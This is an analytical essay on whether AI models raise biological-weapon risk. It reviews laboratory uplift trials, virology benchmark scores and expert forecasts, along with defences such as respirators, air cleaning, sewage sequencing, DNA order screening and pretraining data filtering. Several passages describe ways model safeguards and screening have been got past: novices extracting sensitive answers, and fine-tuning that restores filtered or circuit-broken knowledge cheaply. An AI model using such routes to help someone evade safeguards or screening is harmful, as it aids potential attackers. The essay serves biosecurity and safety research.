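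The result for the group without AI matters as much as the comparison. In eight weeks, five people with internet access but no teacher or chatbot learned to do three tasks that are supposed to require long training. They were only one in fifteen of the group, but so many people have internet access that even a small share of them could be a large number.

Those five people were still a long way from making a weapon. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and Hong and colleagues simplified some tasks and let participants do them separately rather than as one project. Participants did not have to work in secret, and none tried to make or release a dangerous virus. An attacker would face all of these extra difficulties, which lowers the chance of success, but would not have to stop after eight weeks. The trial cannot show whether the added difficulty or the extra time matters more.

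### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The small effect has two main explanations, which lead to different forecasts. Better models will help if novices failed because of bad advice from the models, but they will not help much if novices failed because text cannot teach them to handle cells and equipment.

Hong and colleagues found signs of both. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which suggests they needed to see the techniques done. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and people who used the models more did no better at keeping cells alive. But Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, recalls in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) that the models would also "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

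In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to examine how much the mistakes mattered. They work at SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risk, and at RAND. They studied the DNA assembly task, the only one in which the AI group had done worse. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join, a step that required only a computer.

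According to the participants' notebooks, only 29 people in the AI group used the right pieces with the right method. Twelve of them succeeded, a rate of 41% at the hands-on stage. The original analysis implied a rate of 21%, with 44 people failing at the bench, because it counted 56 of the 60 people in the group who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Many participants had in fact ordered several pieces, some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones.

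That 41% is probably an upper limit, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. The people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands, so correct advice might not have gotten the others as far. Even if it had, about 25 people in the AI group would have completed this task instead of 12, and most of them would still have failed to produce the virus.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. But this finding comes from checking the models' advice, and nobody appears to have published a trial in which novices use 2026 models in a physical laboratory. After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before the reanalysis, which is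 a reason to expect somewhat higher success rates.

The other explanation, a lack of "tacit knowledge" that people learn only by doing, has critics too. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also written for SecureBio, argue that the phrase covers skills of very different difficulty. People can learn manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, but learning to diagnose undocumented experimental failures takes years of practice. They claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

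The trial supports the first part of this, since more than half of the group without AI learned to keep cells alive, a task the researchers had expected to be much harder. The claim about misuse is harder to accept on the public evidence, because Aum failed even though it had people with far more than basic skills. Outsiders also cannot check the claim directly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of a yearly review, notes that key evidence about attackers' technical bottlenecks is confidential and that rules often prohibit testing.

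### Scores on written tests

The case that AI helps attackers rests much more on written tests, above all the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio wrote the test's 322 questions about diagnosing and fixing problems in laboratory experiments. According to the Hindustan Times, about three dozen leading virologists answered parts of the test and averaged 22%. The latest models in May 2026 scored between 55% and 61% without human help, about as well as teams of the best virologists.

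The experts' low average means that the questions are hard, and the models' lead over them is real, but that lead does not establish that the models are dangerous. The questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a developer's score for its own model, describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out an attack. Experts also wrote the questions in technical language, whereas a novice whose cells are dying may not know enough to describe the problem or recognize a wrong answer.

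Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether novices can get this knowledge out of the models. They gave 57 people problems from eight biology tests, all done on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, and 89.6% of them reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

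Despite the 4.16 multiplier, people with AI still got about five in six answers wrong. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post critical of the study, gives average scores of 5% without AI and 17% with it. The ratio of those averages is only 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model. The models working alone often did better than the people using them. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, half of what the latest models score by themselves, though part of that gap reflects the older models the novices had.

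The trial by Hong and colleagues and the study by Zhang and colleagues used several of the same models. AI made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks, but perhaps 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a laboratory task. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. An attacker has to succeed at both. If most would-be attackers fail in the laboratory, a large gain in knowledge adds little to the number who succeed.

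### The skeptics and their opponents

Skeptics had made a similar point before the laboratory trial. In RAND's January 2024 study, Mouton and colleagues asked teams to plan a biological attack. They found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were between teams that could use the chatbots of 2023 and teams with only the internet. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a US government commission on biotechnology reached a similar view about the models of late 2024. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) went furthest, concluding that the available evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. It also called the theories behind those concerns uncertain and recommended more rigorous tests.

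This was a fair judgment of the evidence in 2024, and the laboratory trial later confirmed that high test scores can mislead. But it was based on models that gave weaker answers than today's, and the RAND teams also had to deal with refusals. The results therefore don't show what a person can do with a 2026 model that answers freely. Some experts are still skeptical. In September 2026 Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, judged the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk to be relatively limited, according to enikos.gr's summary of a *New York Times* analysis. He was more worried about specialized models built for biological research.

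Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, by contrast, argued in 2025 that AI companies were underestimating the risk, partly because the companies overestimated tacit knowledge as a barrier. Their main evidence was that general-purpose models could accurately guide a user through recreating live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, a result that *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats. In December 2025, two RAND scientists also demonstrated that commercial models could help with the hardest stage of that work.

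Brent and McKelvey assessed the models' instructions but did not ask novices to follow them. That matters because many novices in the trial, with the same kind of help, chose the wrong materials or failed at the lab work. Brent and McKelvey's evidence therefore applies more directly to people who already know how to work in a laboratory.

### Help for people who already have training

Developers' own studies suggest that trained people gain at least as much from AI as novices do. In January 2024 OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on tasks related to creating a biological threat. With GPT-4, the biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, though neither gain was large enough to rule out chance. Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates for its 2026 system card (the safety report published with a model) on Claude Mythos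 Preview. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet. The graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable.

These are small studies of written plans, which the companies design and grade themselves. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier trials of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants. Nobody has published a laboratory trial with trained biologists. Still, experts plausibly gain more, because they can spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason AI has helped professional researchers in other projects but did little for the novices in their own study.

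If experts do gain most, the attackers whom AI might help include groups like Aum as well as lone amateurs. Very few trained people want to kill strangers, but each starts much closer to success than an amateur does. Tiered access would also be harder to run safely, because trained biologists are the people most likely to pass the vetting. Checking qualifications would not have stopped the government scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters.

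Anthropic's safety policy sets one threshold for help with known weapons, CB-1, and another for help with novel ones, CB-2. It treats CB-1 as reached. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Treating a threshold as reached is a precaution. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background, which is a weaker claim than saying that the models do help.

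Better evidence will take time. In a post for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, writes that setting it up took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while it ran. He proposes a laboratory trial about every six months, with cheaper tests in between. A company could then release a model based on the cheaper tests and tighten its safeguards if the next trial showed a problem.

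Righetti adds that this works only for releases a company can reverse. Published weights cannot be recalled, so a developer who plans to publish a frontier model needs the laboratory evidence beforehand, and at present nobody produces it fast enough. This is a reason to treat open and closed models differently even if the uplift proves small, because discovering a danger late would do much more harm with an open model.

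### How much risk forecasters think AI adds

None of these experiments measures the chance of an epidemic. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 practiced forecasters how likely people are to cause an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 in 2028, and how their answers would change if AI reached certain abilities. The middle column below gives the median expert's answers, and the right-hand column shows what each would amount to if it held for ten years.

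| Situation | Chance per year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI has such abilities, but with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 4% |

Like Righetti's estimate of the risk from lone attackers, these figures are informed beliefs. The fivefold rise shows that the experts see AI as a serious source of risk, but nobody can check it against past epidemics. A median also hides disagreement. In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, which counted accidents as well as attacks, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1% a year, a 200-fold difference.

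That later survey also gives a rough check on the 1.5% forecast. Before it began in the second half of 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, which is close to the condition that the earlier panel expected to raise the risk fivefold. The later panel's median forecast was still 0.3%. This suggests that people react more strongly to a hypothetical test score than to a real one, though the comparison is loose because the two panels had different members.

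Learning the results of the laboratory trial lowered the later panel's median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Parry and colleagues also asked what would raise the forecasters' estimates. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median would rise to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would roughly double the estimated risk, which implies that these forecasters think much of the difficulty of an attack lies outside the tasks in the trial.

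The 0.4% figure matters most for distribution. The median expert thought safeguards and DNA screening together would remove almost all of the risk that AI adds, and the public could keep using the models. But the experts judged the two measures together, so the figure doesn't show how much each contributes. Safeguards do little once people can download a comparable model and disable its safeguards, while screening applies to anyone who orders DNA, whichever model they used.

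The United States has since begun to act on screening. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* for November 2026 lists a *Science* article on new American rules for ordering synthetic DNA, and biosecurity experts gave the rules measured praise. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have outscored the median expert on a test of evading screening, so DNA manufacturers will have to improve their checks as the models improve.

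## Masks, clean air and early detection: the case that biological defense can catch up

A virus whose infections double every five days spreads widely before even a vaccine developed in 100 days is ready, though that vaccine would be in time for a much slower virus. Some defenses slow any airborne pathogen, including a new one, and people can install them years before an outbreak. If they work well enough, the attacker's advantage need not last, and the second premise of the argument for restriction fails.

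### Buterin's alternative to restriction

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, built a general program around this idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it d/acc, a version of defensive acceleration that favors protection people can use without depending on a central authority. The "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. For biology he lists air filters, germicidal light, masks, cheap air quality tests, early detection of epidemics and open-source vaccines. His model is the 19th-century water engineering that defeated cholera. He also hopes people will one day be able to take a nasal-spray vaccine within a month of a pandemic's start.

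Buterin prefers building defenses to limiting access because he distrusts plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power". In nine small Twitter polls, he asked whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or monopolized by a single group with a ten-year lead. The majority chose delay in all nine. He also thinks authorities are often wrong. In *d/acc* (2025), he points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that COVID-19 spreads through the air, a mistake directly relevant to the defenses he wants.

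The 2025 essay also takes up the criticism Buterin found most compelling. If dangerous AI is only a few years away, there may not be time to build the defenses, so somebody has to slow down the dangerous technology too. Buterin proposes legal liability and, if that isn't enough, a way to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. He calls both measures "temporary stopgaps" because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

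Buterin concedes to advocates of restriction that defenses take time to build and that a restriction could provide that time. But he opposes restrictions that apply to only some people and would rather limit everyone equally. A worldwide pause meets that condition, while tiered access and export controls do not.

### How much slowing is enough

Suppose each infected person infects *R* others, and each round of infection takes five days. After 100 days, or 20 rounds, 100 infections become 100 × *R*^20. A virus that doubles every five days has an *R* of 2, so 100 infections become about 105 million. A defense that blocks 29% of transmission lowers *R* to 1.41, which stretches the doubling time to ten days, and 100 infections become about 102,000 instead. A defense that blocks half of transmission lowers *R* to 1, and the outbreak stops growing.

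The right-hand column of the table repeats the calculation for a virus with an *R* of 4, whose cases double every two and a half days.

| Share of transmission blocked | Infections after 100 days, *R* of 2 | Infections after 100 days, *R* of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 105 million | more than the world's population |
| 25% | about 330,000 | more than the world's population |
| 29% | about 102,000 | more than the world's population |
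| 50% | outbreak stops growing | 105 million |
| 75% | outbreak dies out | outbreak stops growing |

The middle column is the best argument for Buterin's program because it shows that mediocre defenses can be enough. Blocking a quarter of transmission prevents more than 99% of the infections in the first 100 days, which gives a fast vaccine time to arrive. These defenses work against any airborne virus, but the right-hand column shows that they work less well against a more contagious one, so an attacker who could obtain such a virus would undo much of the benefit. Clean air also does little against a pathogen that mosquitoes carry.

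### Respirators

A reusable respirator is a rubber mask with replaceable filters that seals against the face and lasts for years. *The four pillars*, an essay on preventing biological catastrophes, proposes that governments stockpile them for critical workers. Forty million at $50 each would cost $2 billion, less than one B-2 bomber. The essay assumes that each mask lets through a hundredth of the particles. If two people wear masks that filter both inhaled and exhaled air, particles from one person must pass through two masks to reach the other, and exposure falls to a ten-thousandth of what it would be without masks.

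American workplace rules assume that a well-fitted half-face respirator lets through no more than a tenth of airborne particles. Even that would cut exposure between two wearers by 99%, provided the masks filter both inhaled and exhaled air. Many reusable models release breath through an unfiltered valve and so protect only the wearer.

Results in ordinary use have been far less impressive. In a trial of about 1,000 health workers in four countries, published in 2022, about 9% of those assigned disposable N95 respirators caught COVID-19, compared with about 10% of those assigned medical masks. Chance could explain the difference. In a trial in Bangladesh, a campaign that raised mask wearing in villages from 13% to 42% reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by about 10%. A mask only works while people wear it, and the health workers could still catch the virus at home or in the canteen.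 Neither trial tested the essay's scenario, in which essential workers wear good respirators throughout their shifts because the disease terrifies them. Those workers would probably wear masks more consistently, but this is a guess.

### Filtered air and ultraviolet light

Once installed, air filters work regardless of how people behave. A fan draws air through a dense filter that traps particles carrying virus. If an infected person breathes out virus at a steady rate, tripling the filtration rate cuts the concentration in the room to a third. Filtering protects people who share a room for hours, but it helps much less when two people talk face to face. A box fan and four furnace filters, together costing about $100, can clean a classroom's air reasonably well.

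The evidence from buildings in use is encouraging but not strong. In a study of 169 elementary schools in Georgia in late 2020, schools that improved their ventilation had 39% fewer COVID-19 cases than schools that did not. The schools with better ventilation may also have been more careful in other ways. An Australian trial published in 2024 found fewer respiratory infections when nursing home residents had air purifiers in their bedrooms, but the difference could be due to chance.

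Ultraviolet light kills microbes in the air. Older germicidal lamps can injure eyes and skin, so installers point them above people's heads. Far-UVC lamps use a shorter wavelength, around 222 nanometers, which barely gets through the dead outer layer of skin, so they can light a whole occupied room. In 2022, researchers at St Andrews, Leeds, Columbia and other universities released bacteria into a room-sized chamber and found that far-UVC lamps cut the number of live bacteria in the air by about 98%. Ventilation would need to replace the air 184 times an hour to match that.

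No people were in that chamber. The lamps also produce some ozone, which reacts with other chemicals indoors, and researchers know little about the effects of years of exposure. The lamps cost hundreds of dollars or more each, and few buildings have them. Laboratory figures also may not predict how well the lamps prevent infections. In the early 1940s, an older type of ultraviolet lamp sharply reduced measles when installed in the classrooms of a Philadelphia school, but later trials elsewhere found little effect, perhaps because the children also met outside class.

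The same problem limits every measure that protects only some places. Suppose half of all transmission happens at home, and filters and lamps block half of what happens everywhere else. They then block 25% of the total, which is the second row of the table. That would greatly slow a virus with an *R* of 2, but one with an *R* of 4 would still infect most of the world.

Funders are beginning to pay for the missing studies. According to SEJ's *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026), the US government is spending $150 million on new technology for clean indoor air. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists a grant of $754,525 for a far-UVC study at the University of Pretoria. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, is also asking for cheap ways to check that respirators and air disinfection work.

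### Finding a virus nobody is looking for

Most tests for a virus look for a particular genetic sequence, so they cannot find a virus that nobody has described. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample of sewage. Software then looks for any sequence that becomes more common week after week, as a spreading virus's would. This could reveal an outbreak before doctors notice it, especially one in which people infect others long before they feel ill.

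A new virus contributes only a tiny share of the genetic material in sewage, so a laboratory has to read an enormous number of fragments to detect it. Reading ten times as many would reveal the virus at roughly a tenth as many infections. If infections double every five days, that gives about 17 days of extra warning. If filters and masks have slowed the doubling time to ten days, it gives about 33. Early detection is therefore more useful where other defenses have already slowed the spread.

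The national wastewater network the United States set up in 2020 mostly tests for viruses already on its list. SecureBio, the nonprofit that wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, works on detecting unknown ones, and Open Philanthropy gave $3.43 million to its sequencing project. In 2026 SecureBio announced that a grant from the OpenAI Foundation would pay for a three-day early-warning system. SecureBio also evaluates OpenAI's models for biological risk, and it says that separate leadership and budgets keep the grant from influencing those evaluations.

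BioWatch, an earlier American detection program, places air samplers in cities to catch the release of a biological agent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) recounts that naturally occurring microbes often set it off, and officials lost trust in the alarms. Sequencing could have the same problem. If 200 cities ran a test every day and one test in a thousand gave a false alarm, officials would have to investigate 73 false alarms a year. They would also have to be willing to act on a real alarm before anyone was seriously ill.

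### Checking DNA orders

Screening DNA orders comes earlier than all of these defenses and may stop an attacker from making the pathogen. The manufacturer compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Members of an industry consortium, which estimates that it has about 80% of the world market, have done this voluntarily since 2009. A 2024 US framework tied screening to federal research funding, and the 2026 rules build on it.

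This barrier has gaps too. An attacker may find a supplier that doesn't screen. Screening lists also cover only the sequences on them. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* calls static lists insufficient once novel organisms become relatively easy to design, a capability it considers well beyond today's AI. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a team at Microsoft got past the existing safeguards and then helped fix them. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, a company that develops screening tools, is trying to judge sequences by what they do instead of by their resemblance to known threats.

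Screening DNA orders is also a restriction, but a much narrower one than withholding a model. Few people ever order DNA, the check is cheap, and it works the same way whether the customer used a closed model, an open one or a textbook. People who object to limits on AI have little reason to object to screening.

### Who is paying, and for what

OpenAI describes part of its work as "defensive acceleration." In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, and in May it launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives approved developers free access to the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names Fourth Eon as one of the first participants. The program also gives access to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which is working on treatments, to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, and to CEPI for its effort to produce vaccines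 in 100 days. *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants for Health, AI Safety* (Almeida, 2026) reports that OpenAI's philanthropic arm promised at least $1 billion in a year, though biological defense will share the money with several other causes.

Rosalind Biodefense follows half of Buterin's idea. It speeds up defense, but OpenAI keeps the model closed and decides who counts as a defender, whereas Buterin wants defensive technology that works without anyone having to trust the people in charge. The program is therefore also a form of tiered access. It suggests that restricting access and speeding up defense can be combined, although a small public health laboratory that OpenAI turns down may disagree.

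Governments are spending mostly on medicines and vaccines. In August 2026 BARDA, the US agency that develops and buys medical countermeasures, raised a prize for antiviral drugs to $150 million. According to ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026), the nine winning teams get $2.5 million each to work on drugs against two virus families that include dengue, Zika and chikungunya. Mosquitoes spread these viruses, so the drugs would cover a route of infection that clean air doesn't, but they would not help against a respiratory virus. Britain's latest £54 million, described in the Science and Technology Facilities Council's *UK government and UKRI invest £54m to tackle biosecurity threats*, covers epidemic preparedness, livestock vaccines and antibiotic resistance. Neither government is using this money to buy respirators on the scale of the $2 billion proposal.

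RAND's August 2026 strategy treats all these measures as complements. It includes nine measures, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*. In an interview with RAND, Steph Guerra, who led the study, groups them into four layers. The first manages who can get dangerous information, through model safeguards and vetted access. The others are screening to keep attackers from getting materials, monitoring to catch misuse early, and a fast response combined with reliable ways of tracing attacks to their source, to discourage people from trying.

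Guerra argues that no layer of defense stops everyone. Safeguards on a model might stop a lone attacker but would barely hinder a government with a weapons program, which early detection and tracing might deter. She also thinks most of the dangerous thresholds in AI and biology have not yet been crossed. The strategy therefore supports Buterin's belief that defenses are worth building now but contradicts the idea that they make limits on access unnecessary.

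### Cheap on paper

Governments can neglect even inexpensive defenses. The United States handed out tens of millions of respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and did not fully replace them. In March 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million N95s, while officials thought a year-long pandemic might need 3.5 billion masks. Weak political incentives were the obstacle, not price. Officials get little credit for stockpiling masks in a year without a pandemic, or for maintaining air filters that need changing every few months.

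Buterin's comparison with water also weakens his case because sewers took a long time to build. London began building its main sewers in 1859, after repeated cholera epidemics, and finished them around 1875. A city can install air filters faster than it can dig sewers, but fitting out most of the world's schools, offices and buses would still take many years. If a virus were released in the meantime, most buildings would be no better protected than they are now.

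A critique published in July 2026 goes further and questions whether defensive technology makes the world safer at all. It calls the view that innovation alone can secure a lasting advantage for defenders "naive defensive acceleration." Its main example involves three invented countries. Attacking the second country costs the first three times what the second spends on defense (3:1), while attacking the first costs the second only a sixth of what the first spends (1:6). The product of the two ratios is 1:2, which favors attack overall. The first country then builds walls that raise the second ratio to 1:1, so the product becomes 3:1 and favors defense.

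But a third country has a stock of contagious weapons that it has not used until now, for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear. If the balance with the third country becomes 1:50, the geometric mean of the balances in the two conflicts is about 1:4, and attackers now have the advantage across the region as a whole.

The numbers are invented, and the example works only if one country is protected while others are exposed. If the same filters and masks are available everywhere, the attacker is safer at home but can infect fewer people abroad. The critique is also about rivalry between states, and it makes an exception for lone attackers. Since limits on AI distribution mainly target small groups, the critique weakens the case for relying on defense against governments much more than it strengthens the case for restricting models.

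### Whether AI speeds up the slow parts

According to the fourth premise, giving defenders the same AI would not close the gap. Whether that is true depends on which part of the work takes the most time. Moderna finalized the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after the genome was published, so an AI that produced the design instantly would have saved less than 1% of the 326 days it took for Britain to authorize a vaccine. Developers spent the rest testing, enrolling tens of thousands of volunteers, waiting for some of them to fall ill, and building up production.

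OpenAI's list of uses for GPT-Rosalind is almost entirely desk work, such as reviewing literature, designing protocols, building models and running simulations. Some of this could indirectly shorten the slow parts of biological defense. Choosing better candidates means fewer failed trials, and a prototype vaccine that researchers have already tested for safety could enter large trials sooner. AI might also help design cheaper lamps or filters, but it does not recruit trial volunteers, fill vials or install filters in classrooms.

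Attackers face a similar limit, since AI helped novices in the 2025 laboratory trial much less than it helped people working on computer-based problems. But defenders have far more physical work to do, so they remain behind even if AI helps both sides equally with desk work. The fourth premise therefore holds for vaccines made after an outbreak begins.

Access to the most capable AI matters less for respirators and clean air, which need money and installation far more than a better model. A government would still have to buy masks for its stockpile, and could do so, whether or not access was restricted.

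## Removing hazardous biology from a model instead of withholding the model

Data filtering, the narrowest of the restrictions, would let a developer publish a capable new model that lacks knowledge of dangerous pathogens. If filtering works, attackers lose the dangerous capability, and everyone else loses much less than they would if the model were closed.

### From a word list to a finished model

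A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. To filter that text, a developer first has to choose what counts as hazardous. Published studies mostly use a stand-in for hazardous material, because a list of dangerous documents would itself be dangerous. The usual stand-in is WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on biology that relates to weapons but is harmless in itself.

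The developer then filters out hazardous documents, using a list of suspicious terms, a classifier that estimates how hazardous each document is, or both, and trains a model from scratch on the rest. Finally, the developer tests the model on the hazardous subject, on neighboring subjects such as ordinary biology, and on everything else, ideally comparing it with an otherwise identical model trained on the full collection. If the weights will be public, the tests should also include an attempt to restore the missing knowledge.

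Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, which is why fine-tuning undoes it so easily. Unlearning is meant to remove a subject from a finished model, but in most experiments a little fine-tuning brings the subject back. A model trained on filtered data never learned the subject, so someone who wants it to know the subject has to collect suitable material and train the model on it.

### Deep Ignorance

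*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025) reports a detailed trial of the idea by researchers mainly from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains open models, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). They searched the training data for terms taken from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, or 8.42% of the main collection. A gentler version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which let harmless ones back in. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

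The result was hard to measure. WMDP-Bio offers four answers to each question, so random guessing should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder format, in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them.

In the harder format, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but not as low as models treated with circuit breaking, which disrupts how an already trained model processes hazardous text. Filtering caused no clear loss on subjects outside biology.

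Filtering's advantage over circuit breaking appeared when the researchers trained the finished models further. Even training on unrelated, harmless text soon undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge. The filtered models also resisted training on 305 million tokens of text on hazardous subjects, in 10,000 rounds of updates, which was more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. In a University of Oxford announcement, Stephen Casper, one of the lead researchers, said the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

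That claim is too strong. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat the 10,000 rounds as roughly the amount of training that restores the lost ability, and estimate that it would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that the amount is small in absolute terms, since anyone able to run a hundred rounds could probably run thousands.

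O'Brien and colleagues think the real obstacle for an attacker is getting the hazardous material that the developer left out. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in. If they are right, the protection depends on how hard that material is to get, which nobody has measured for language models.

A filtered model can also use hazardous text that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant summary was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood every attack they tried.

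They point out that anyone who can find the text can also read it, so the model may add little. This argument is reasonable for facts but less so for troubleshooting, where a novice with the right paper may still need someone to explain why an experiment failed. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could find an answer in a passage, which is much easier than troubleshooting.

### Does filtering still work in larger models?

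So far, the evidence suggests that a larger model would not work out the missing knowledge from everything else it has learned. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology. They chose medicine because models this small have no dangerous abilities to measure.

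Rathi and Radford tested deleting whole documents and deleting only the medical passages within them. Deleting passages preserves the rest of, for example, an article on indoor farming that has one sentence about salmonella. With passage filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size. For the same loss of medical knowledge, passage filtering also did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

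*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters and suggests an explanation. Small models improve at every subject mainly by learning how language works, which they can do from any text. Larger models have already learned that, so more of their improvement in a subject has to come from documents about it. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has published a comparable test at the size of leading open models, which are far larger and much better at reasoning.

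In an Anthropic experiment, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* reported a 33% reduction in harmful capability, measured by how far the model scored above chance. On a test where guessing scores 25%, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which cut the margin above chance from 8.7 points to 5.8. Because neither model scored far above chance, the experiment provides little evidence of how filtering would affect a model with more knowledge of these weapons. Tests of general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant loss, while stricter filtering mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

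Chen and colleagues also found that a filter's quality is hard to judge in advance. In a trial on artificial documents, their most accurate classifier was a large model with written instructions about what to flag. But when they used it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than a model trained without filtering. A developer may therefore have to train an entire model to learn whether a filter works, which is very expensive for a leading model. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

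Several leading companies say they filter hazardous material out of their training data. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025 and found no company that had explained precisely what it removed or how it measured the effect. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the companies' filters work better than the ones in these experiments.

### Models of genes and proteins

Some models that learn from DNA or protein sequences, much as chatbots learn from text, could also help someone work on a pathogen. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein or to design new proteins. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of notable models, reports that 95% of leading language models have safeguards, compared with 1.4% of biological models that are not language models.

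The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, but kept viruses that infect bacteria. ESM3's developers removed many viral proteins from the training data for the published version of their protein model. As intended, both models did poorly on tests involving the missing viruses.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), including *Superintelligence Strategy* co-author Dan Hendrycks, tested how well data exclusion holds up by training Evo 2 on some of the missing virus data. The model soon became competent on other viruses closely related to those in the new data, but much longer training improved its performance on more distant relatives only slightly or not at all.

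Wei and colleagues also tested whether the model could rank mutations by their effect on human viruses, using a scale on which 0 means no relationship with laboratory measurements and 1 means perfect agreement. Fine-tuning raised Evo 2's score from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of an unfiltered protein model. They conclude that filtering is not enough by itself. Still, 0.164 is a weak correlation, so both models ranked the mutations poorly. Nobody knows how Evo 2 would have scored if its developers had not filtered viruses out of its training data.

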